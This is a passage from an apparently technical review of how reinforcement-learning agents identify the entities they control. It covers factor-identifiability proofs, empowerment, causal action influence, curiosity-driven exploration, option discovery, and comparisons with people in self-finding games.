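- The *forward loss* rewards the model for picking the true next state out of a batch of 128.
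- The *inverse loss* rewards it for working out the action from the states before and after.
- The *ratio loss* trains one classifier per action. Its log-odds are $\sum_i [E(z'_i,a,z) - E(z'_i,a_0,z)]$, plus a correction for how often the agent took each action.
- The *policy loss* trains a network to estimate those action frequencies for the correction.

The objective has no reconstruction term. It includes the ratio loss because good prediction alone doesn't separate the factors. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for states with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Under suitable conditions, a model that predicts its own next features from the current ones and the action recovers the true state, but only up to a rotation or reflection. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives features proportional to $x+y$ and $x-y$,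 and the model predicts as well with these as with $x$ and $y$.

### When the separation is provable

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that each of ACF's features corresponds to exactly one true factor, possibly on a different scale and in a different order, if the encoder is smooth and invertible and four conditions hold:

1. The possible states form one connected region, and each state produces a different picture, with smooth maps in both directions.
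2. For every factor, some action has an effect that differs enough from the no-op's.
3. The energies match the true log-probabilities.
4. For each action, the difference between its energy and the no-op's varies with at most one learned feature.

The last condition is *sparsity*, which the mixed features $x+y$ and $x-y$ violate. The ratio for "right" depends on $x$, which is half the sum of the two features, so the ratio varies with both.

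The proof compares two descriptions of the same ratio. The ratio for an action varies with one true factor because of the cancellation above, and with one learned feature because of sparsity. By the chain rule, both can be true only if that feature depends on that factor and no other. This holds for every factor, since each has an action that affects it.

Each feature follows the same factor, either the column or the row, across the whole grid. Because the states form one connected region, a feature could switch between the two only if its derivative with respect to the column reached zero somewhere. At that point the feature would depend on no factor at all, which an invertible encoder doesn't allow.

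### Four small games

The team tested ACF on 32-by-32-pixel images, using 150,000 recorded steps per game that covered the range of states and actions. In Grid2D, a dot moves in two dimensions. In FourRooms, the agent can turn as well as move, so the effect of "forward" depends on which way it is facing. In Taxi, the agent has to collect and deliver a passenger on a five-by-five grid. In DoorKey, it has to pick up a key and open a door.

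The team measured how well the matching feature predicted each true factor ($R^2$), after correcting for what the other true factors already revealed. A perfect method scores 1. GCL is a general method that separates hidden variables by telling real data from fake. DMS searches for a sparse, fixed set of links between actions and factors. The Markov method uses forward and inverse training but isn't designed to separate the factors.

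| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 0.996 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.494 |
| GCL | 0.982 | 0.151 | 0.532 | 0.402 |
| DMS | 0.632 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.220 |
| Markov | 0.521 | 0.081 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

ACF's advantage is large only in FourRooms. "Forward" changes the column when the agent faces east and the row when it faces north, so DMS's fixed links don't match its effects. In Taxi and DoorKey, the 95% confidence intervals for ACF and GCL overlap over five runs each.

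The scores also show how ACF performs when its assumptions fail. In Taxi, the passenger moves only by riding in the taxi, so no action moves the passenger alone. In DoorKey, no action changes the door's location within a game. An earlier version of the paper reports that ACF did not recover the door's vertical position. ACF's features in DoorKey also overlapped more than the average suggests. In a typical run, one of them predicted a factor other than its own with an $R^2$ of about 0.71, the worst result of the four methods on this measure.

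The team then used the Taxi features for planning. A planner with ACF's features earned more reward than one with any other learned features, but less than one with expert-designed features. GCL's features gave slightly more accurate predictions than ACF's but worse plans. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that GCL may have lost information that mattered for the task.

### Does training find the sparse solution?

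The theorem assumes sparsity. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the ratio loss produces it, because each classifier has to find what makes its action distinctive. There is some reason to doubt this conjecture.

In the derivation, each classifier compares an action with the no-op, but in training its negative examples come from all the other actions. Suppose the colour switch changes the lamp's colour with probability 0.90, and the agent uses the power switch, the colour switch and the no-op equally often. If the lamp comes on and its colour stays the same, the probability that the agent flipped the power switch is 94%. If the colour changes too, the probability is only 66%, because the agent may have flipped the colour switch just as the power flickered. The best classifier for the power switch therefore also uses the colour, which sparsity rules out. The other losses act on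 the same energies and may counteract this, so the conjecture could still be true of the whole method.

The team's test of the losses in DoorKey doesn't settle the matter. Removing the ratio loss lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.51, with overlapping confidence intervals, while removing the forward loss lowered it to 0.20. Much of the improvement over the Markov method seems to come from giving each feature its own energy, since a version that made only that change and kept the Markov method's losses scored 0.49.

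### When the conditions fail

ACF needs a no-op more than the methods that only locate the avatar do, since those can use almost any baseline. If the lamp's owner can't leave both switches alone, the ratio between the power switch and the colour switch depends on both factors, and neither cancels out. *DWM* (2026), which separates the world's own changes from the agent's, also relies on a no-op.

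ACF also requires an action's effect to appear in the next picture. Firing a rocket's engine changes its speed at once but its position only a step later, so ACF would treat speed as controllable but not position, even though the picture shows position. Thomas and colleagues also trained policies three steps long to capture changes that take several actions, but Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues leave delayed effects to future work. They also point out in their October 2025 preprint that an agent may need to identify variables it can't control at all.

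Freeway's cars are such variables, so the theorem doesn't cover the game, but part of the proof still applies. If sparsity holds, the feature that responds to "up" can't depend on the cars, because the ratio for "up" doesn't depend on them. The cars' features may still be mixed with one another or with the chicken's height. The result still improves on selectivity, which favored the car, but none of the four test games has a distractor that moves by itself, so they don't test this improvement.

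Identical objects break the first condition, as they do for AC-State, because swapping two of them changes the state but not the picture. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning*, tested a related method that learns from pictures before and after a known change. It separated the positions of several balls almost perfectly when the balls had distinguishable colours. With $k$ indistinguishable balls, its score was at most $1/k$, which would be 1/4 for the earlier puzzle with four squares. They fix this by first dividing the picture into objects, then applying the same encoder to each and working out which object changed. Sharing the encoder also reduces the number of kinds of change the method needs to learn from by a factor of $k$.

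### From factors to a body

Learning every factor perfectly still doesn't identify the avatar, because one entity can have several factors. A single square has a column and a row, and the agent in FourRooms also has a direction. With two digits on the screen, the agent learns four coordinates, but neither selectivity nor ACF's theorem determines which column and row belong to the same digit.

One way to group factors is by the pixels they affect. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) describe an object as a group of hidden variables that determines its own set of pixels. They assume that no pixel depends on two objects at once, and that an object's pixels can't be split into two parts with independent information. Two parts are independent if the number of variables that each depends on adds up to the number for the whole.

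A plain white square's column affects the pixels at its left and right edges, its row affects those at the top and bottom, and only the corners respond to both. The left and right edges, including the corners, therefore depend on two variables, and the rest of the top and bottom edges depend on one. These counts add up to three, but the whole outline depends on only two variables, so the parts belong to the same object. Two separate squares depend on two variables each and four in total, so they are different objects. Brady and colleagues prove that an invertible model finds the right groups of variables if its own decoder also draws each pixel from a single group. ACF has no decoder, so it would need one to use this test.

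The assumption about pixels fails when one object passes in front of another. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) weakens this assumption by letting different objects interact, as long as their interactions are simpler than those between parts of a single object. *Factored Latent Action World Models* instead divides a video into parts that each have their own latent action. This suits a scene with several players, but it can't show which one the agent controls without a record of the key presses.

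After the agent has grouped its factors, it still has to choose which group is its avatar. In DoorKey, the agent's position, the key and the door can all respond within one step, so direct control alone doesn't identify the avatar. But the door responds only when the agent is in the right place to open it, while the agent's position or direction responds in almost every state. The agent could use ACF's energies to count how often each group responds, meaning how often the group's energies for some action differ from those for the no-op, and take the group with the highest count as its avatar. If two groups respond all the time, as the two digits did, the agent has two avatars.

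## Measuring the agent's influence and rewarding it

Counting how often an entity responds can show which one the agent controls, but not how much the agent could do with it. A lamp and the agent's avatar might both respond at every step, but the lamp can only be on or off, while the avatar can move in four directions. Some researchers therefore measure influence in bits. They often use the result as an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself in addition to or instead of the task's reward, to encourage it to seek situations where its actions have more influence.

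### Empowerment

*Empowerment*, a measure from 2005, is the most information that an agent's actions can send to what it senses later. Its inventors, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as an organism's potential to imprint information on its environment in a way that its own sensors can pick up again. For $n$ actions starting from state $s$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s),$$

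where $S_n$ is what the agent senses after the last action. The maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do and not on what it usually does.

If each sequence of actions has one definite result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain. Take an agent on a grid that can move in four directions or stay where it is:

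| Position | Cells within 1 step | Bits | Cells within 2 steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

Unreliable control lowers the figure, as it did for the earlier avatar that sometimes slipped.

Empowerment measures how much the agent controls, not which entity it controls. In the puzzle with four squares, it is the same whether the keys move A or B. It also depends on what the agent can sense. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent senses the box's position, its five-step empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If it can't sense the box, empowerment is the same everywhere. This suggests comparing entities by computing empowerment separately for each one, using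 a sensor that reports only that entity.

The number of steps is hard to choose. Five-step empowerment is unaffected by a box ten cells away. Ten-step empowerment would take the box into account, but there are almost ten million sequences of ten actions. With a long enough horizon, the agent can get anywhere from anywhere, so every position has the same empowerment and the measure gives the agent no reason to prefer one.

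### One object in one situation

*Causal action influence*, the measure of Seitzer and colleagues, applies to a single object $j$ in the current state:

$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j;\, A \mid S = s),$$

with the action $A$ drawn uniformly at random. Put a gripper directly to the left of a box, with the same five actions as before. Only "right" moves the box, so the agent's influence on it is 0.72 bits. Two cells away, it is 0. Choosing "right" half the time would raise the 0.72 to 1 bit, which is the one-step empowerment for a sensor that reports only the box. Causal action influence is never higher than this maximum, but it is easier to compute because nobody has to search for the best way to choose actions.

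A robot arm moves continuously, so its program can't count outcomes. Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network that takes the state and an action and predicts a normal distribution over the object's next position. They then draw $K = 64$ random actions and compute

$$\hat C^j(s) = \frac1K \sum_{i=1}^K D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p(s'_j \mid s, a_i)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac1K\textstyle\sum_k p(s'_j \mid s, a_k)\Big),$$

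where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the network makes the same prediction for all 64 actions, the estimate is 0, however uncertain that prediction is. An object that moves about unpredictably by itself therefore doesn't count as controlled.

The team tested whether this estimate could detect when a simulated arm was able to move an object. The estimate had an average precision of 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for a contact sensor and 0.73 for the object's unpredictability alone. The contact sensor was at a disadvantage because the team derived the correct answers from how far the arm could move in one step, so an arm within one step of the object counted as in control before touching it.

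Seitzer and colleagues used the measure to speed up learning in three ways:

- **As a reward.** Without any reward for a task, the arm learned within 2,000 attempts to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. Added to the task's reward, a bonus for influence let the agent reach a 60% success rate four times faster. Too large a bonus made it neglect the task.
- **To choose exploratory actions.** Instead of exploring with a random action, the agent took the one of the 64 whose predicted result differed most from the average. This roughly halved the experience it needed.
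- **To choose what to practise on.** Their agent learns by replaying stored attempts. The team ranked these by total influence and replayed the top one twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Learning was 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than with a standard method that favours surprising moments.

All three depend on the arm first reaching the object by accident. Seitzer and colleagues point out that a robot rarely has control of the object early in training. While the estimate is near zero everywhere, the reward doesn't guide the agent, and the second method falls back on random actions. If the network has been trained only on data in which the object stays still, it will probably predict that the object stays still after every action, even when the arm is right beside it. An estimate of zero can therefore mean either that the agent can't move the object or that it has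 never tried. Rewarding the agent for visiting states where several models disagree could help it find out which, and Seitzer and colleagues found such a reward to be a viable alternative to theirs in their comparison.

The program also received the object's coordinates and didn't have to work out which object mattered. An agent looking for its avatar would have to repeat the calculation for every entity.

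### Curiosity about what the agent controls

A *curious* agent rewards itself when its predictions fail, because a failed prediction usually means that there is something to learn. But leaves in the wind are always hard to predict, so an agent that tries to predict every pixel may watch them forever. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, dealt with this by making predictions only about features from an inverse model. Let $\phi(s)$ be the features of picture $s$. A forward model predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

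$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the reward. The leaves reveal nothing about the agent's action, so the features can omit them.

The team tested this *curiosity module* in a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was for finding a vest 270 steps away. An agent without curiosity never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. It still succeeded when the team replaced 40% of the picture with random noise, whereas an agent that was curious about pixels did much worse. In Super Mario Bros., an agent driven only by curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level. It then kept falling into a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross, and never discovered the rest of the level.

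Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as another driver's car. Inverse models don't guarantee this, because the car may not help predict the agent's last action. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists this as a possible weakness.

They also found that the inverse model helped less than one might expect. Across 48 Atari games, agents that learned only from curiosity about inverse-model features outscored random play in 75% of games, compared with 70% for agents that used features from an untrained network with random weights. The learned features seemed to carry over better to new levels of Mario. But ordinary Atari games may have so little uncontrollable noise to filter out that any reasonable summary of the picture works.

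*Never Give Up*, an agent from 2020, uses inverse-model features to measure *episodic novelty*. It rewards itself when its current features are unlike any it has stored since the episode began. This resembles the visit-count bonus of Choi and colleagues, but with learned features in place of the avatar's position. *Agent57*, from the same year, uses the same idea. Lintunen and Machado describe both agents as using a one-step inverse model to focus novelty on what the agent can control.

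### A television with a remote control

Inverse-model features can exclude noise that the agent doesn't affect, but not noise that it causes. Burda and colleagues put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning with both inverse-model features and random features, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. The inverse model can identify the new action only from the change on the screen, so its features have to describe the screen. The forward model can't predict which channel will come next, so its error never goes away.

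Suppose one of the agent's five actions switches to one of nine other channels at random. Even a perfect forward model has $\log_2 9 = 3.2$ bits of uncertainty about each switch, and more channels would increase it. Causal action influence is more robust because the action determines whether the channel changes, not which channel comes next. The influence is therefore 0.72 bits for any number of channels, the same as for the gripper beside the box.

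That still wouldn't free an agent rewarded for influence, because the agent could earn the 0.72 bits at every step by staying within reach of the remote, without even pressing the button. Episodic novelty should fade once the agent has seen all ten channels, but the memory starts empty in the next episode, and a television that showed fresh static after each press might never become familiar.

### Following control from one entity to the next

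Causal action influence looks one step ahead, so it misses latent control, such as the player's control of the ball in Breakout. Seitzer and colleagues left such chains to future work, but *Mega-Reward* had already proposed a way to follow them. Song and colleagues divide the screen into 4 by 4 cells and start with the attention mask of Choi and colleagues, which shows how strongly the last action controlled each cell. They then train a second model to predict each cell's next contents from all the cells in the previous frame. Its weights, $\alpha(c, c')$, indicate how much the old contents of cell $c'$ determine the new contents of cell $c$. The total control over cell $c$ at time $t$ is

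$$g_t(c) = \rho \sum_{c'} \alpha(c,c')\, g_{t-1}(c') + \alpha(c, a_{t-1}),$$

where $\alpha(c, a_{t-1})$ is the cell's weight in the mask and $\rho = 0.99$ makes older influence count slightly less. The agent's reward is the increase in $g$, added up over all the cells.

In Pong, only the cell with the player's paddle has a high value at first. When the paddle hits the ball, the paddle's old position helps predict where the ball goes, so some of the control passes to the ball's cell. If the opponent then misses, some also passes to the displayed score. The method can follow these chains even when the number of steps isn't specified in advance.

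Song and colleagues trained agents on 18 Atari games with this reward alone and hid the score on the screen. Their reward did best in 13 of the games when compared with six other intrinsic rewards, including curiosity and a version of empowerment. One of the six was their own reward without delayed control, which scored 125 in Breakout against 225 for the full version. They describe the result as human-level play, though the agent was well ahead of professional players in seven games, close to them in two and behind in nine. Later agents have passed many of these 2019 scores, but the comparison between direct and delayed control is still informative.

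They also used the map of controlled cells to hide the rest of the screen from a novelty-seeking agent. In Montezuma's Revenge with added noise, this raised the agent's score from 313 to 7,934. Choi and colleagues' mask alone gave 7,138, so most of the benefit came from direct control. The noise in this test did not depend on the agent's actions. A television that the agent could operate with a remote control would count as controlled, so the map would leave it visible.

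Some games flash the entire screen for a few seconds when the player dies. The agent measures this as control over the whole screen, so it learns to get itself killed. A camera that moves with the player causes a similar error.

### Influence and usefulness

Having more influence doesn't always help an agent achieve its goals, and the flashing screen is an extreme case of this. Supporters of empowerment had long conjectured that an agent in a highly empowered state would be well prepared for whatever task came next. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this conjecture in *The Geometry of Empowerment* and showed where it fails.

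One can measure an agent's influence by giving it a set of *skills*, or ways of behaving, and calculating how much information the choice of skill carries about where the agent ends up. The agent then learns the reward of each state and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Suppose there are finitely many states, and their rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. The best skill's expected reward is then, on average, at least about half the amount of information, measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). So even if the agent has no idea which states will be valuable, having a large choice of distinguishable futures guarantees it some reward on average.

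This is only a lower bound, and a state with more empowerment can still be worse. Ji and colleagues compare two states, and we can add numbers to a simple version of their example. From the first state, the agent can reliably enter either of two rooms, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. From the second, it can aim for any of three rooms, but it enters the one it wants only 85% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two at random. That gives it 0.83 bits. If the reward in each room is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the agent can expect a reward of 0.56 from the first state and 0.66 from the second. The second state is better despite having less empowerment, because the third room adds more expected reward than the lower reliability takes away.

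Ji and colleagues prove that when states are continuous and the reward changes smoothly with them, empowerment can grow without limit while its benefit shrinks towards zero. For example, a robot that can place its finger at any of a thousand distinguishable points along one millimetre has about 10 bits of empowerment, but all thousand points give nearly the same reward. Empowerment can also be useless in a world with finitely many states, if the rewards depend mainly on differences that the agent's skills don't affect.

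They also separate two quantities that researchers sometimes confuse. *Potential* empowerment is the maximum defined earlier, and an agent that seeks it goes where it has the most options. In one of their small grids, the agent picks up a key that opens more of the map and then waits in the middle. *Effective* empowerment is the information that the agent's existing skills carry. Most practical methods for learning skills increase effective empowerment, so the agent learns to use the options it has but not to go where it would have more.

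### Discovered options

In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado used controllability to select goals rather than to reward influence. Their Atari agent, Wayfarer, uses a multi-step inverse model to decide which changes on the screen are worth pursuing, and then learns *options*, which are skills that each run for several steps.

Wayfarer first looks for features that change slowly as it plays. In a building with two large rooms and a narrow door, for example, an agent that moves about at random stays in one room for a long time, so "which room" is a slow feature. Changing it means getting through the door, which random key presses seldom do. For each of five slow features $u_i$, the agent learns one option that increases the feature and one that decreases it. The reward for the first is

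$$u_i(x_{t+n}) - u_i(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the picture at time $t$ and $n$ is 3 steps. The second option's reward is the same number with the opposite sign. The agent then learns from the game's score when to use an option and when to press single keys.

Slowness alone is a poor guide to what the agent controls in Freeway, where the slowest feature followed the two slowest cars. When the features also had to help predict the agent's actions, the slowest one followed the chicken's vertical position instead.

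Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten difficult games that the designers of Agent57 had singled out. The table gives median scores for six of them after 200 million frames. DreamerV3, which learns partly from imagined experience, plays several copies of a game at once, while Rainbow and Wayfarer each play only one.

| Game | Wayfarer | DreamerV3 | Rainbow | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5,108 | 2,524 | 0 | 4,753 |
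| Private Eye | 40,468 | 39,990 | 100 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,625 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Freeway | 33.7 | 33.5 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| Beam Rider | 5,168 | 33,864 | 17,143 | 16,927 |
| Pitfall! | −2.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 6,464 |

Across all ten games, Wayfarer did better than earlier agents that learn from a single copy of the game and about as well as DreamerV3. Its advantage is in games where the agent has to travel a long way before it scores. In Freeway, all three agents play almost perfectly, so finding the chicken can't raise the score much. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer scored below the 11,618 that Choi and colleagues reported with their visit counts, though they used more than twice as much play.

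In shorter runs of 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median score relative to humans was 2.5 times as high with options as without them, but its mean was only 1.2 times as high. Restricting the slow features to what the agent controls also helped. Lintunen and Machado tuned the version without this restriction only on Montezuma's Revenge, so the comparison may somewhat understate its performance in the other games.

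Wayfarer's rewards should also make the agent less likely to get stuck at the television. An option that raises a feature by changing the channel loses that reward when a later press lowers the feature again, so random switching earns little in the long run. The agent could still waste one of its ten options on changing channels. Lintunen and Machado did not test it with a television.

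## People and reinforcement learning agents in games where the avatar is unknown

The methods described so far were designed to find what the agent controls. A person playing a new game has no such program, and neither does an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns only from its score. *What Would It Mean for a Machine to Have a Self?* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2022) compares the two on a series of simple video games, called self-finding tasks, where several things on the screen could be the player's avatar and playing well depends on working out which one is. In the version published in 2023, *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, 124 people played nearly as well as possible. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, although the same algorithms learn much more complex games.

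### What the best player would do

A small made-up game shows how this can happen. A corridor has 15 cells, with a goal G in the middle and a square five cells away on either side:

```
. . A . . . . G . . . . B . .
```

The squares look identical. In each round, a coin toss decides which of them the "left" and "right" keys will move, and the other one stays still. A player who knows which square the keys move needs five presses. A player who doesn't know can press "right" and watch. If A moves, it needs four more presses, for a total of five. If B moves, it is now six cells from the goal, so the round takes seven. The average is six presses, one more than for a player who knows, and no strategy can beat that.

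The best player therefore starts with a test move to identify its avatar, then heads for the goal. Half of the time, the test move is also the first step toward the goal. People who score close to the optimum in games like this must be doing something equivalent, though we can't tell from their scores whether they do it deliberately.

Suppose an agent learns from reward which key to press in each picture, and the squares start in different places each round, so their positions don't reveal which one has just moved. With the squares as drawn above, "right" is the correct key in half of the rounds and "left" in the other half. An agent that always presses "right" never reaches the goal when it controls B. One that presses keys at random reaches it after 50 presses on average. More training on single pictures won't help, because a single picture doesn't show which square the agent controls.

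Atari researchers usually show the agent the last few frames, which would be enough here to identify the square it controls because only one square moves. If the other square moved by itself, the agent would also need to know which key it had pressed, but many standard agents receive only the frames. Even an agent with all of this would have to learn that the right key depends on that information, which takes these algorithms a lot of trial and error.

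An agent doesn't need to identify its avatar in a game where the avatar is always the same. If the keys always moved the left-hand square, the agent could win every round by pressing "right" out of habit. This is probably why an algorithm can excel at Atari games and still do badly at a much simpler game in which it has to work out which entity it controls.

### What people know before they start

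One objection to the comparison is that the people had years of experience with keyboards and other games. The algorithms started with none and were designed to learn one fixed task over a long time.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) measured some of this prior knowledge with a game in which the player has to fetch a key before opening a door. In the original version, nearly everyone went to the key first. When the researchers replaced the objects with blocks of plain colour, only 42 of 120 players did. Players also took longer with the plain blocks, and longer still when the objects' appearances suggested the wrong meanings.

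Knowing what objects mean can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021), 300 people played a set of 90 small games in which every object was a plain block, with colours that varied at random from player to player. The researchers told players which keys they could press (the arrows and the space bar) but left them to work out the rules of each game for themselves. They still generally finished a game within 1,000 actions. Nobody had pointed out their avatars, so they evidently found them while playing.

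When the avatar is unknown, people probably benefit most from expecting that they control something on the screen and that it will keep responding to them for a while. An agent that doesn't expect to have an avatar has no reason to test which entity it controls. Familiarity with arrow keys helps less. In the earlier puzzle with four squares, not knowing what a key did added only about one press.

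The comparison is a fair test of whether these algorithms, as people normally use them, can find their avatar in an unfamiliar game. It is weak evidence that they lack some special human faculty, because a difference in previous experience could produce the same gap. Despite this objection, De Freitas and colleagues' advice that engineers should aim for algorithms that can find their avatar still holds.

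### A program with the background knowledge built in

Tsividis and colleagues tried to close the gap by building much of that knowledge into a program, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). EMPA receives a list of objects and their locations instead of pixels. It assumes that a game consists of classes of objects that each move in a characteristic way, rules for what happens when two objects touch, and conditions for winning and losing. Even with only ten classes, these assumptions allow more than $10^{37}$ different games. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find the rules that best explain what it has seen, then plans by simulating the game.

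To compare players, the team gave each one a score for learning efficiency, which rewards both getting far and getting there quickly. A player who wins $w$ of a game's $L$ levels in $n$ steps scores

$$\kappa = \frac{w}{L} \cdot \frac{w}{n}.$$

Winning all five levels of a game in 500 steps gives an efficiency score of 0.01. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of them.

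Tsividis and colleagues warn against treating DDQN as a serious rival. In its best configuration, the share of actions it chose at random fell from 100% to 10% over the first 100,000 steps, so it was still choosing 99% of its actions at random at step 1,000, by which point most people had finished. They made the comparison to estimate how much an agent might gain from human-like knowledge.

EMPA's results don't show that it can find its avatar, because the researchers told it which object that was. They did this to reduce the computation needed for large-scale testing, and say that EMPA's existing inference methods could identify the avatar if given more hypotheses. The extra hypotheses should be manageable. If any of ten classes could be the avatar, there would be ten times as many possible games, but a few key presses would eliminate most of the additional ones.

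EMPA's way of exploring would be harder to adapt. It starts each new game by waiting 15 steps to see how things move, which helps it learn about the distractors but can't show which object the keys control. It then plans informative collisions, such as touching a door with its avatar to see what happens, and it can't plan those without knowing what its avatar is. Between these two stages, it would need to press keys to find its avatar. These presses could be random, although random exploration is a poor way to learn the rest of the game. A version of EMPA that took random actions instead of planning experiments failed badly in games where it had to do several things in the right order before it could find out how to win.

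EMPA also assumes that all objects of the same class behave alike. That assumption is false in a scene with identical squares where only one responds to the keys. Tsividis and colleagues suggest that a future version could infer sub-types within a class, which might solve this.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

People also adapt better than deep reinforcement learning agents when a familiar game becomes easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while the game ran. In one version of Freeway, the cars stand still, so crossing the road is trivial. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the player.

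The Pong change matters because the opponent normally follows the ball up and down, and earlier research had found that agents learn to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Maps of the image regions that influence such an agent's decisions highlight the ball and both paddles, but they don't show what the agent uses each one for. Similarly, an attention mask that settles on the avatar doesn't show that the agent treats the avatar as the thing it controls.

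About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. The researchers avoided professional gamers, who might do well at any game. People's average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents had trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents did worse.

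Part of the difference comes from the test, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, whereas the agents had finished training. A fairer comparison would let the agents keep learning too, or count only each person's first attempt. But the test doesn't explain the whole difference, because an agent that had learned to cross the road by looking for gaps in the traffic shouldn't need new training when the cars stop.

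Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels. These agents handled colour changes well but still had trouble with most gameplay changes. The best of them, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. Dividing the scene into objects therefore helps, but it doesn't ensure that an agent learns what each object is for.

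The altered versions of Freeway and Pong don't test whether a player can find its avatar, because the player still controls the same chicken or paddle. A more direct test would connect the joystick to Freeway's second chicken. A person would probably notice within a second or two. An agent that had learned to press "up" whenever there was a gap in front of the left chicken would keep responding to gaps in front of that chicken instead of the one it now controlled.

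### Training an agent to test first

An agent without EMPA's built-in knowledge could learn to behave like the best player in the corridor by training on many games in which its avatar varies. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *AMAGO-2* (2024) describes a version in which the agent's policy is a sequence model, a network that takes in the history so far. The network can adapt during a game by using its memory, without changing its weights.

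In the corridor, such an agent would learn to test because testing increases its reward. Suppose the avatar stays the same for ten attempts in a row. An agent that identifies the avatar once and remembers it needs an average of 51 presses for all ten, while one that starts over each time needs 60. Training for the highest total reward over the ten attempts would favour the first agent. *AMAGO-2* contrasts this objective with one that counts only the last attempt. Under that objective, the agent could spend the first nine attempts experimenting without losing any reward that counts, which would be useful if its avatar were hard to find.

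*Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses when agents can adapt quickly in this way. They can do so, for example, when there are a few *revealing policies*, which collect highly informative data whatever the new task is. The agent can follow one of them for a while and then identify the task without further interaction. Pressing a key and watching is a revealing policy for the corridor, because it identifies the avatar whichever square that is. But if control could pass to the other square halfway through a round, the agent would have to keep checking.

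Meta-training would answer the complaint that the algorithms had no relevant practice, but the result would depend on which games they practised. An agent trained only on corridors might learn to keep pressing "right" when the left square moves, a rule that would be useless for a submarine in open water. To show that an agent had learned to look for its avatar in general, researchers would have to test it on kinds of games absent from its training. If it succeeded, the human advantage in self-finding games would seem to come more from varied childhood experience than from a special faculty. Tsividis and colleagues leave open how much of people's knowledge machines could acquire from experience alone.

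### A body with a tag

De Freitas and colleagues examine the proposal that a minimal self is a representation of one's body at a particular place and time, and a tag that marks this body as the agent taking the actions. An agent that represents every square on the screen but hasn't tagged one of them as itself doesn't yet know where it is.

In *The computational self*, the philosopher L. A. Paul, one of De Freitas's co-authors, calls the corresponding task in a video game the *avatar problem*. She proposes that people solve the same problem in ordinary life by combining what they see and what they feel their body doing with outside views of themselves, which lets them represent themselves as an agent with a body in the world. Zhou (2023), in *Reverse-engineering the Self*, explains the idea with a map that has a "you are here" dot. A traveller can study the map in detail and still be lost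 until she connects the dot with herself.

The tag has a simple mathematical counterpart in the puzzle with four squares. The agent updated each square's probability of being its avatar after every key press, and the square with the highest current probability carries the tag. The tag also has to affect what the agent does. A car approaching square B is a reason to press a key only if B is the agent's own square. *The roots of self-awareness*, by Anderson and Perlis, also makes this link to motivation central to its definition of self-representation.

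The puzzle is a special case of a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that can't see the whole state and has to act on probabilities. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* argues that POMDPs, as researchers usually interpret them, don't explicitly represent people's habit of solving problems from their own position in the world. Its extended model separates facts about where things are from facts about where the agent is. A second level selects which problem the agent should solve. In Zhou's example, someone wakes in a dark room and gropes for the light switch. She then sees the clock, realises she is late for a meeting, and has to replace her old problem with a new one.

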